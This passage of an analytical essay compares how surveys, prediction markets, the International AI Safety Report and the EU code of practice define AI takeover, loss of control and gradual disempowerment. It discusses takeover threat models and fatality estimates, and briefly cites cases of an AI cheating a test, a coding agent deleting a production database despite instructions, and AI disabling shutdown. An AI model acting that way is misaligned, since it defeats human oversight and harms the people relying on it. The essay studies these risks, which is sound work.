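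He concedes that a takeover may not be an objectively terrible future. But he includes all 22 points in the 46% because humanity would have given up control over its destiny and he expects the result to be pretty bad on average. His estimates therefore separate death from loss of control much better than loss of control from loss of value. Readers can't work out from these numbers how likely he thinks it is that indifferent AI systems take over and things turn out fine.

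### Starting from the catastrophe

Carlsmith's last two premises go from disempowerment to catastrophe, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) starts with the catastrophe and works back to its possible causes. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimate the probability of several scenarios that might have led to it.

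The survey used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which refers to "desirable future development", and counted a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition explicitly included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential, which can happen without anyone losing power.

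The scenarios, two of which come from an earlier essay by Christiano, were:

- Superintelligence. A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains "very little of what we value".
- Influence-seeking AI. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Humans go extinct or "permanently lose all influence over the future".
- Easy-to-measure goals. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humans permanently lose "some influence".
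- War. Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe with their own weapons.
- Misuse. Somebody deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of these scenarios and 20% for a catch-all category. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a total of 50%. But respondents disagreed widely, and for each scenario at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

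On its own, "permanently lose some influence" would be a very easy condition to meet, covering benevolent AI rule and perhaps even a modest shift of power to machines. It covers neither in this survey, because respondents have already assumed that the future is ruined. Since that assumption is about value, the scenarios can describe changes in power without implying that every such change is a catastrophe.

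However, the share of catastrophes that involve misaligned AI doesn't show how often such AI leads to catastrophe. Suppose one researcher gives AI a 20% chance of gaining control, expects half of those futures to go well, and puts another 10% on AI catastrophes that don't involve AI control. A second researcher gives AI only a 10% chance of gaining control, expects that always to go badly, and also puts 10% on other AI catastrophes. Both would say that AI control accounts for half of all catastrophes, so the survey would record the same answer even though only the first researcher expects some futures under AI control to go well.

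Respondents also estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. The median is surprisingly low compared with the 30% median for Bensinger's intentions question, which left out most misuse and war. Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" may sound milder than "existential catastrophe", which some respondents may have taken to mean extinction.

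It isn't possible to tell how much of the gap is due to the wording, because the surveys differed in other ways too. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, which is known for its pessimism, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Bensinger let people write in any probability, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with many more options below 10% than above 90%.

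### More recent forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe, has since forecast in more detail what would follow an AI takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), he assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. He estimates a 25% chance that the takeover causes human extinction within 300 years, and expects it to kill about half of the people now living.

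Most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from AI systems expanding their industry until the Earth is uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the systems could eventually reach by less than a billionth. He gives perhaps an 85% chance that the systems would care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, either for their own reasons or because others would reward them. A commenter who accepted much of the reasoning put that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

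Greenblatt's definition of takeover covers AI systems that go egregiously against their developers' intentions. An AI that seized power and used it benevolently would probably count, though it would not under Christiano's definition. Systems that gained power through trade and largely kept their side of the deals would not count. Greenblatt's definition therefore excludes the peaceful economic takeover that he had earlier described as an existential catastrophe.

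He also counts some changes to living people as deaths. If an AI rewired everyone's brains to approve of it, the forecast would count them as dead, even if they were content. This covers an extreme version of the preference-shaping that troubled Bensinger's respondent, but not gradual persuasion.

Greenblatt says that an AI takeover without extinction would still disempower humans and would probably make the future much less good. He gives numbers for death after a takeover, but no probability for this loss of value.

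Forecasts still rarely separate losing control from losing a good future. A few researchers do so in their own essays, and Forethought separates survival from the quality of the future without asking who holds power. But the latest AI Impacts survey and the studies that borrowed its wording combine extinction with disempowerment, and the Forecasting Research Institute's latest catastrophe questions count only deaths. None of these surveys gives a separate probability for a future in which people live well but have permanently lost the final say.

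## Prediction platforms and their resolution criteria

Someone eventually has to settle each question on a prediction platform, so a question about disempowerment needs a definition of the term. Metaculus, which combines its members' forecasts into a community prediction, aims to write questions precisely enough that everyone knows in advance which outcomes count. Manifold runs markets in which users bet play money on an answer, and the answer's price serves as its probability.

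### Administrative disempowerment

In August 2024, Metaculus and Manifold each opened a question titled *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* On Metaculus, 16 forecasters gave it a probability of 7.9% in January 2025. Manifold's market had five traders and a probability of 34% in December 2025, the same figures as in March. Neither probability is very informative, because so few people took part.

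The criteria are more interesting. The question resolves yes if credible sources report that AI systems have done at least one of these things in some country:

- Assets: kept at least 1% of the population from all or a "non-trivial fraction" of their financial assets for a year or more, or kept domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- Voting: in a liberal democracy, prevented at least 5% of citizens of voting age from taking part in a national election, for instance by throwing out their votes.
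- Travel: in a single year, restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, through travel bans or by revoking documents such as passports and driving licences.
- Internet: in a single year, restricted more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for at least three months.
- Housing and work: legally restricted more than 5% of citizens' access to housing or jobs of a certain type, or in a certain area, for at least a year.

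None of these conditions requires humans to lose the final say over anything. One Manifold user complained that the criteria seem far from what most people would take "administrative disempowerment" to mean. The user thought the term sounded more like an AI taking over a whole national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force.

The complaint seems right, because a well-run public service could meet the criteria. Suppose a country of 10 million people uses AI to check drivers' eyesight tests and medical records, and the system suspends 350,000 licences for three months or more while their holders get treatment. The roads become safer, anyone can appeal to a human doctor, and parliament can scrap the scheme at any time. The question could still resolve yes, because more than 3% of residents have lost a document they need for travel.

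Manifold's reference cases show that ordinary administration can come close to meeting its criteria for disempowerment. In 2019/2020, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts for reasons linked to possible financial crime. If each account had belonged to a different person and stayed frozen for a year, the freezes would have affected slightly more than 1% of the UK's population. An AI system that took over this work could meet the condition on assets without treating customers any worse than the banks did. The voting condition is harder to meet through ordinary administration. People who can't vote because of a felony conviction make up about 2.5% of the US voting-age population, which is half the threshold.

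The criteria don't explain when an AI system is "responsible" for a restriction. If the AI only recommends suspensions and an official signs them, a judge could reasonably decide either way. Whether the official really decides or just approves whatever the AI recommends matters, because it distinguishes AI advisers that people can still dismiss from gradual displacement.

The criteria also miss cases that people would call disempowerment. A benevolent AI could take over a government, or the world, without affecting anyone's bank account, passport or internet connection. If it abolished elections, the voting condition might not be met either, because there would be no national election to exclude anyone from.

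### The study behind the question

The question makes more sense as a warning sign than as a definition of disempowerment. It comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study, where its name ends with "warning shot". The platforms left those words out of their titles.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which earlier events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. The writers tried to keep the original ideas and make each question easy to settle, but they also adjusted thresholds that made a yes or a no too close to certain. An event that almost certainly won't happen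 is a poor indicator, so the writers may have avoided thresholds as drastic as the fall of a government.

To compare the questions, the researchers estimated how much learning the answer to each one would change people's minds on average, weighting each possible answer by how likely those people thought it was. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the one on administrative disempowerment ranked first both for superforecasters who doubted the danger of extinction and for experts who were concerned about it.

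| | Skeptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 8 | 5 |
| Mean probability of the event by 2030 | 16% | 37% |
| Mean factor by which the event would multiply their extinction risk | 13.4 | 1.9 |

The 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a probability of 0.5% but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. Without this person the average is:

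(8 × 13.4 − 100) / 7 ≈ 1.0

So the other seven, on average, wouldn't have changed their estimates, though they thought the event much more likely, at 18%. One explanation is that respondents had different events in mind. Someone who imagined faulty fraud software or an overzealous licensing office would find the event fairly likely and not very informative about extinction, while someone who imagined AI seizing control of the state would find it very unlikely and terrifying. The study can't confirm this, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on ratings from so few people. Within each group, no difference in average rating between questions was statistically significant.

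Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100* covers the same link. Its two traders put the chance of the population falling below 5,000 at 34% if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030, and at 8% if it doesn't. The 34% matches the price in the other market, but here it is the probability of near-extinction given disempowerment, not the probability of disempowerment.

Questions about AI gaining power seem to be rare on these platforms. McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 longer-term questions about AI, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, and found only two about AI systems developing power-seeking or deceptive behaviour.

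### Counting deaths and measuring value

A much older question, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The question does not refer to human power. In March 2025 the community prediction from 241 forecasters was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%.

With 8 billion people alive, a 95% fall would leave 400 million. This threshold is much easier to reach than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe, which is a million survivors. The question's resolution depends only on the number of deaths, so it doesn't matter whether the survivors are free or held prisoner by an AI. An AI that took over without killing many people wouldn't meet the threshold, however it treated them afterward.

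The 45% is conditional on an AI catastrophe occurring. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and agrees with the community prediction would give the 95% fall a probability of 4.5%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite approach and asked about value. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* asks what the reason for the good result will be. Yudkowsky counts an outcome as okay if it meets two conditions:

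1. It has "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" that a positive Singularity could have achieved. The ideal he has in mind is an AI that correctly works out and carries out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. "Cosmopolitan" means that the good lives of other kinds of minds count too.
2. Existing humans don't suffer death or "any other awful fates".

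Neither condition specifies who is in charge. In February 2026 the leading answer among 593 traders, at 19%, was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and rewarding it until it is unfailingly nice and "determined to make the cosmos a lovely place". This sounds a lot like benevolent AI rule, though the answer doesn't specify whether humans could overrule the AI. In another answer, at 3% in an earlier snapshot of the market, nobody manages to align the AI, but its strange motives happen to produce a universe full of cheerful life.

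A future can also fail to be okay without anyone losing power. If humans kept AI as a tool, lived well and never left the solar system, they might achieve far less than 20% of the attainable value. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't rule out counting permanent loss of self-government as an awful fate, so a trader could say that rule by even the kindest AI fails the second condition.

The market's prices don't show how likely an okay outcome is, because traders have to assume that one occurs. Yudkowsky also warns that people assign a possibility more total probability when it is split into many subcategories. His list has 15 routes to success, labelled A to O, and he points out that being able to write many such stories need not make success more likely. One answer is a joke about this bias, and traders priced it at 3%.

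### Benevolent gods as an answer

Some platform questions give benevolent AI rule an option of its own, using a classification by two computer scientists. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe these possible futures:

- AI-Fizzle. AI runs out of steam and has less impact than people now expect.
- Futurama. AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better, and remains a tool.
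- AI-Dystopia. The technology is much the same as in Futurama, but it enriches a tiny elite, expands surveillance and takes away people's ability to refuse orders.
- Singularia. AI becomes something like an alien civilization, far beyond humans, and its members treat people "like benevolent gods".
- Paperclipalypse. AI is just as powerful, but it is hostile or indifferent to humans and causes their extinction.

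Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gives forecasters Aaronson's five worlds as options. So do Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, which moderators will resolve, and *Which AI future will we get?*, which its creator will resolve.

| | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, moderators decide | Manifold, creator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
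| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| Participants | 230 | 77 | 69 |
| Year of settlement | 2050 | 2150 | 2150 |

By autumn 2025 the Metaculus question had 245 forecasters, who gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%.

These questions list Singularia as a separate option, which makes them unusually useful for studying the ambiguity in "disempowerment". AI ends up in charge in both Singularia and Paperclipalypse, but only Paperclipalypse is a disaster for people. On the July figures from Metaculus, the probability of disempowerment is 16.5% without Singularia and 36.5% with it. In the market that moderators will settle, the corresponding figures are 7% and 45%. Both calculations leave out AI-Dystopia, where ordinary people lose power to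 other humans.

Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that their five worlds don't cover every possibility. A hostile AI that keeps millions of people alive fits none of them well, because in AI-Dystopia humans still hold the power and in Paperclipalypse everyone dies. They also note that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked below the post where a world of cyborgs would belong, Aaronson replied that it depends on how a person feels about being one: Singularia for those who would love it, AI-Dystopia for those who would hate it and Futurama for everyone else. On Manifold, a trader asked what happens if there are several gods and only some are benevolent, a case the market's rules don't cover.

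### Who settles the question, and who gets paid

If everyone dies, nobody can settle a market on extinction or collect the winnings, and this affects prices in advance. Suppose a "yes" share pays 1 if humanity dies out, and a "no" share pays 1 if it survives. A trader who cares only about spending the winnings can ignore every future in which everyone is dead, and the "no" share pays out in all the others. It is therefore a good purchase at any price below 1, whether the trader thinks extinction is 1% or 90% likely. If enough traders think this way, the price of "yes" falls towards zero and does not reflect how likely they think extinction is.

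The effect on bets about disempowerment that leaves survivors is harder to predict. If a kind AI gave people everything they wanted, traders' winnings would be worth little. Under a hostile AI, traders might be unable to claim their winnings. Either way, they have some reason to prefer bets on worlds like Futurama, where money still matters and the platform still operates.

Metaculus doesn't pay out bets, so its forecasters have no winnings that a catastrophe could make worthless. But its Ragnarök question won't resolve until June 2101, when most of the people who answered it will probably be dead, so the prospect of a good score can't motivate them much.

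Long waits also allow contradictory prices to persist. In the two Manifold markets on the five worlds, Singularia is priced at 38% in one and 19% in the other. If both prices were available on the same day, a trader could bet against it in the first for 0.62 and on it in the second for 0.19. As long as both markets resolved the same way, the trader would get back 1 for an outlay of 0.81, a profit of 23%. Over about 124 years, that is less than 0.2% a year. One trader noticed the duplication and mentioned it for anyone who "cares about arbitrage in 120 years". According to the market's description, its date is too late for profit-seeking bets.

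People bet anyway, for various reasons. When someone on Manifold asked what the point of betting yes was, another user answered that the perceived probability might rise in the future. A trader with that strategy is predicting other traders, and can make money without being right about AI. In the comments on Manifold's okay-outcome question, one user offered to help another sell their position and put the money into something that would resolve sooner. The other user declined, writing that they valued the survival of family and friends above winning any of these bets. That is a good reason to care about the question, but it doesn't make the market's probability more likely to be accurate.

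Manifold also has a version of the okay-outcome market in which users submitted the answers. In one snapshot, with 349 traders, the two leading answers were "We create a truth economy" and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz". Traders who expected someone to settle the market soon would have had a strong incentive to bet against both.

Questions about permanent outcomes are hard to resolve even if the world survives and the traders are patient. The share of attainable value that Yudkowsky asks about depends on everything that will ever happen, so a judge could only estimate it when his market closes in 2200. Moderators living under benevolent gods in 2150 couldn't know whether the gods would stay benevolent. The administrative disempowerment question avoids this problem by using periods of three months to a year, which is partly why it can count a temporary inconvenience as disempowerment.

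The judges might not be free to answer honestly. One commenter joked that if AI-Dystopia comes true, the market will have to resolve as Singularia. The problem is serious for any question about who holds power, because whoever wins that power may also control the judges.

*Which AI future will we get?* is, according to its creator, as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. He plans to use the market's prices as a guide to resolving it, though he may depart from them if he thinks they are mistaken or manipulated. This gives traders a reason to bet on whatever they expect others to bet on, so the price can become self-confirming even if nobody learns anything about AI.

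### Resolution councils

Appointed judges can settle questions that no public source can answer. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of suggested questions for Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgement to estimate quantities such as the computing power used for the largest AI training run, or the share of GDP that goes to salaries. These quantities have true values even if nobody publishes them, and a panel of specialists could probably estimate them fairly accurately.

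A council could also fix some faults in the administrative disempowerment question. Its members could refuse to count the eyesight scheme, and could count an AI that ran a government without affecting anyone's passport. They could also consider whether officials ever reject the AI's advice, which no threshold in the current criteria measures. Forecasters would then have to predict the council's judgment as well as the events themselves, but that drawback seems acceptable if the question is then about disempowerment itself.

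A council is much less useful for resolving questions about permanent disempowerment. It would have to outlast the event, stay independent of whoever had taken power and estimate whether humans could ever regain control. The list includes a question about how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from much larger training runs, with a comment that having a council resolve it might defeat the point, since the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

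Platforms could instead ask traders to predict the probability of permanent disempowerment that a council of experts will state in 2030. Traders would get paid before most of the feared outcomes, so their incentives would be much better. But they would be forecasting expert opinion, and the council's number would be as ambiguous as the survey answers unless its members first agreed on what they meant by permanent disempowerment.

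The council could be most useful by publishing rulings on imagined cases before anyone bets. If it ruled that an unauthorized but kind AI ruler counts as disempowerment and that a freely chosen handover doesn't, even forecasters who disagreed with those rulings could answer the same question. Such rulings wouldn't require anyone to survive a catastrophe or confirm that a loss of control was permanent.

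## Loss of control and gradual disempowerment in risk reports

Risk reports and codes of practice also have to define the danger, but they rarely give it a probability. Their definitions set out what governments should prepare for or what AI companies should test. Most refer to "loss of control" rather than disempowerment, and according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they often don't explain what control is or what exactly humans would lose.

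### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley commissioned a series of reports on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February. It drew on more than 100 AI experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It defines a loss of control scenario as one in which at least one general-purpose AI system runs outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

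The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that this didn't settle borderline cases where recovery might be possible but extremely difficult and expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases, so a loss of control doesn't have to be permanent.

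A footnote distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control through their own behaviour. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that they gradually lose control. The chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how likely loss of control is. They write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

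They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. These are all factual matters, but the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises also disagreed widely about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so the list is probably incomplete.

Taken literally, the definition covers an aligned AI that humans can neither direct nor shut down, because it has no condition about how the AI treats people. It also covers a deliberate, irrevocable handover of control, because it has no exception for consent.

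The rest of the chapter makes both cases less clear. It lists three factors required for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a "harmful propensity" to use them, and a deployment environment that gives the AI an opportunity. Bengio and colleagues also describe the second factor as a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, which isn't quite the same as a harmful propensity. An AI that seized the world and ran it kindly would conflict with human intentions, but its propensity might not be harmful. An AI that received power by general agreement would fit neither description.

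A case would still count as loss of control if a few people consented to it. The chapter allows for someone deliberately directing an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be good. It doesn't discuss cases where nearly everyone agrees to give up control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition for planning emergency responses. It explains in a footnote that irreversible scenarios won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but are likely to lock in a less than ideal future, ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity. The word "likely" allows for a small chance of a good outcome.

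### The EU's code of practice

The European Union defines loss of control as "risks from humans losing the ability" to reliably direct, change or switch off a model. The definition appears in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code released on July 10, 2025, to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The chapter lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced AI to test and secure their models.

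An aligned AI that humans can't shut down meets the code's condition more easily than the Safety Report's. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, even if the model still follows every other instruction. The loss doesn't have to be lasting either, because the code treats irreversibility as contributing to a systemic risk rather than as a requirement.

The phrase "risks from", however, makes the missing off switch a source of risk rather than the risk itself. A company could therefore argue that a model certain to behave well poses no risk even without an off switch. A regulator would probably reject that argument, since people want an off switch in case the company is wrong about its model.

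The code lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate tendencies that can lead to systemic risk. A benevolent usurper is misaligned with human intent but not with human values, so it still has one of the listed tendencies even if people live well under its rule.

A deliberate handover is harder to classify. People don't normally say they have lost something they chose to give away, but after the handover humans would have none of the three abilities, and the code doesn't mention consent. The AI Act's general definition of systemic risk doesn't exclude the handover either. It requires a significant impact on the EU market, which can come from a model's reach or its harmful effects, and an AI that governed Europe would have that reach.

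This ambiguity matters less to a regulator than to a forecaster. A company should check whether people can shut its model down regardless of what it expects the model to do, so a definition that includes some harmless cases causes few problems for a regulator. In a forecast, including the same cases could add several percentage points to the estimated probability.

Stix and colleagues raise a different problem with the EU wording, under which loss of control may already be happening. When an AI cheats on a test to get a high score, its user has arguably failed to direct it reliably. They also mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told explicitly not to change anything. Neither case meets the Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control.

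### Adding harm to the definition

Some other definitions include bad consequences. Stix and colleagues quote one from the research organization RAND, in which a failure of human oversight leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal instead lists several kinds of behaviour, any of which meets its definition. One is subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, so an AI that disabled its off switch would count even if it did so for everyone's benefit.

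Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by economic damage, their proxy for how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of those ended in human extinction. Their mildest category covers damage below about $1.4 billion, and their worst, "strict" loss of control, covers events as severe and permanent as extinction.

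Stix and colleagues describe the top of their scale as an existential catastrophe, citing Ord's idea of destroying humanity's potential, but then restate it as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". Benevolent AI rule would fit the second definition, yet it would do no economic damage and might make everyone much richer. They avoid this conflict between the two definitions by leaving positive outcomes out of their study. They also leave out human disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain for their method.

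### How influence could fade without a takeover

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humans can lose control without AI gaining it. The best-known account of a loss without any seizure of power comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do, and find two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, and so can't neglect them too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. (Some research from 2026 uses "disempowerment" for the effects of chatbots on individual users, which is a different subject.)

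In the economy, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions will lose out to one that doesn't. Wages then shrink, so households have less influence over what the economy produces.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that badly harmed its followers' communities tended to disappear when those communities failed. If AI systems create and spread most ideas, and increasingly consume them too, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human followers.

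States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on security forces who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. A state that automated its policing and surveillance could also stop protests before they began.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy system could easily make matters worse when it tries to correct a failing one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government's payments, and it no longer needs their taxes. Their loss of economic power has led to a loss of political power, even though the policy did what its supporters wanted.

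One system's influence on another can also do direct harm. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising to make replacement easier, much as the tobacco industry used its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Because firms, governments and individuals all have reasons to rely more on AI, people may be losing influence everywhere at once.

In gradual disempowerment, society as a whole can drift away from what people want even while each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The official definitions therefore fit it badly. The EU code is about humans losing control of "a model", but in this scenario a company might be able to switch off any of its models and only lose business to competitors that kept theirs running. The Safety Report's definition requires systems outside anyone's control, but these systems all have owners who can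 give them orders. Only the report's footnote on passive loss of control describes the process well.

### Lost influence or expected harm

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system, whether an AI or a whole economy, gives people what they want. Their main argument is that economies, cultures and states become less aligned as they stop depending on people, until humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. At the extreme, people can't get what they need to stay alive. They call this an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources that AI systems could put to other uses.

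This argument rests on expected harm. Influence matters because people without it can't stop the systems around them from neglecting them. If those systems somehow kept giving people what they wanted, the argument wouldn't show that anything terrible had happened, unless people also wanted influence for its own sake.

They also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. They call the economic version an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. Here the loss of influence seems to be enough by itself to make the outcome bad. But in the same passage nearly all economic activity ends up serving goals irrelevant to humans, so much of the lost potential could come from wasted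 resources rather than the loss of control. They say relative disempowerment in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself" but worry about where it might lead.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would be a catastrophe mostly because of the harm it would cause, though one passage can also be read as treating the loss of control as catastrophic in itself. This difference might matter if AI gradually took over all important decisions but then used the world's resources much as people would have chosen. They think such a future is unlikely by default, but they don't say clearly whether it would be a catastrophe.

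Their proposed measures are more consistently about control. They include AI's share of GDP (tracked separately from the shares of labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. A country could do badly on all these measures while its people were healthy and content.

### Would aligned assistants prevent it?

Ryan Greenblatt, who also criticized the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, disagrees with the claim that aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough. He argues that if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented their interests and managed their property, these AIs would see the danger at least as clearly as Kulveit and colleagues do, and would work to prevent it on their owners' behalf. This is probably the strongest objection, because Greenblatt accepts the economic pressures and asks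 why capable representatives would let them ruin the people they serve.

In an online discussion soon after the paper appeared, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. For example, rival states with brilliant AI diplomats could still end up in an arms race. The co-author compared this to monkeys whose forest lies next to a human city. Some humans represent the monkeys honestly, but other humans out-earn them, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land and go broke paying rent. The co-author was unsure about this, and said it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

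The monkey example shows that loyalty may not be enough if a representative has to devote effort to its client that competitors can devote to growth. But it assumes that some powerful parties have no obligation to the monkeys. Greenblatt's objection is much stronger if people's AIs control most of the world's wealth from the start than if many people have no such AI or little property for it to protect.

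Even if the representatives succeed, people may disagree about whether humans have kept their power. Another participant in the discussion compared an AI that stays fully under its user's direction to prosthetic legs, rather than a sedan chair carried by others. Someone with prosthetic legs still decides where to walk. If someone relies on their AI's recommendation to approve plans they can't understand, it is less clear that they still decide anything.

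Others in the discussion didn't mind the loss of influence, as long as a better and smarter system replaced human control. If someone with this view also expects the new system to treat people well, the main argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* could only persuade them that this expectation is too optimistic.

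## Which wordings count benevolent AI rule as a catastrophe

If an AI seized control of the world and governed it well, that would count as a loss of control under the EU's code of practice, but not as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. The table below applies these and other wordings to the seven test scenarios. "Yes" means the scenario counts as the bad outcome the wording describes.

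*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has the most purely control-based definition in the table. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost effective influence over AI's objectives and the rules that govern it, and will never have a realistic way to regain that influence. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) has a shorter version that would get the same answers in the table, in which humans lose their "current autonomy and dominance" in relation to other beings and the environment.

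Each cell follows the wording itself and ignores any commentary around it. The scenarios leave out some details that affect the answers, so the table also assumes that:

- the AI that causes extinction acts on its own;
- the benevolent usurper's developers didn't intend it to take power;
- world GDP includes what AI systems produce;
- self-government isn't most of what makes a future valuable.

Without the last assumption, the benevolent usurper would also count under the wordings of Bostrom and Ord, Bensinger, and Carlsmith's full argument.

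| What it tests | Wording | Extinction | Hostile rule | Benevolent usurper | Chosen handover | Gradual displacement | Human regime | Dismissible advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, permanent loss of influence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| Control | Forecasting Research Institute, displacement of humans | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
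| Control | International AI Safety Report, loss of control | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear | no | no |
| Control | EU code of practice, loss of control | yes | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no | no |
| Control | Greenblatt's two conditions | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Control | Carlsmith, disempowerment premise | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Value | Bostrom and Ord, existential catastrophe | yes | yes | no | no | unclear | unclear | no |
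| Value | Carlsmith, all six premises | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Value | Bensinger, intentions question | yes | yes | no | no | unclear | no | no |
| Value | Christiano, AI takeover | yes | yes | no | no | unclear | no | no |
| Value | Forecasting Research Institute, six harms | yes | yes | no | no | unclear | unclear | no |
| Deaths or output | Forecasting Research Institute, existential catastrophe | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
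| Deaths | Thresholds of 95% (Metaculus) and 10% (Forecasting Research Institute) | yes | unclear | no | no | no | no | no |
| Restrictions | Metaculus and Manifold, administrative disempowerment | unclear | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Left to respondent | AI Impacts, general question | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | no |
| Left to respondent | AI Impacts, control question | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear | no | no |

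### How the wordings differ

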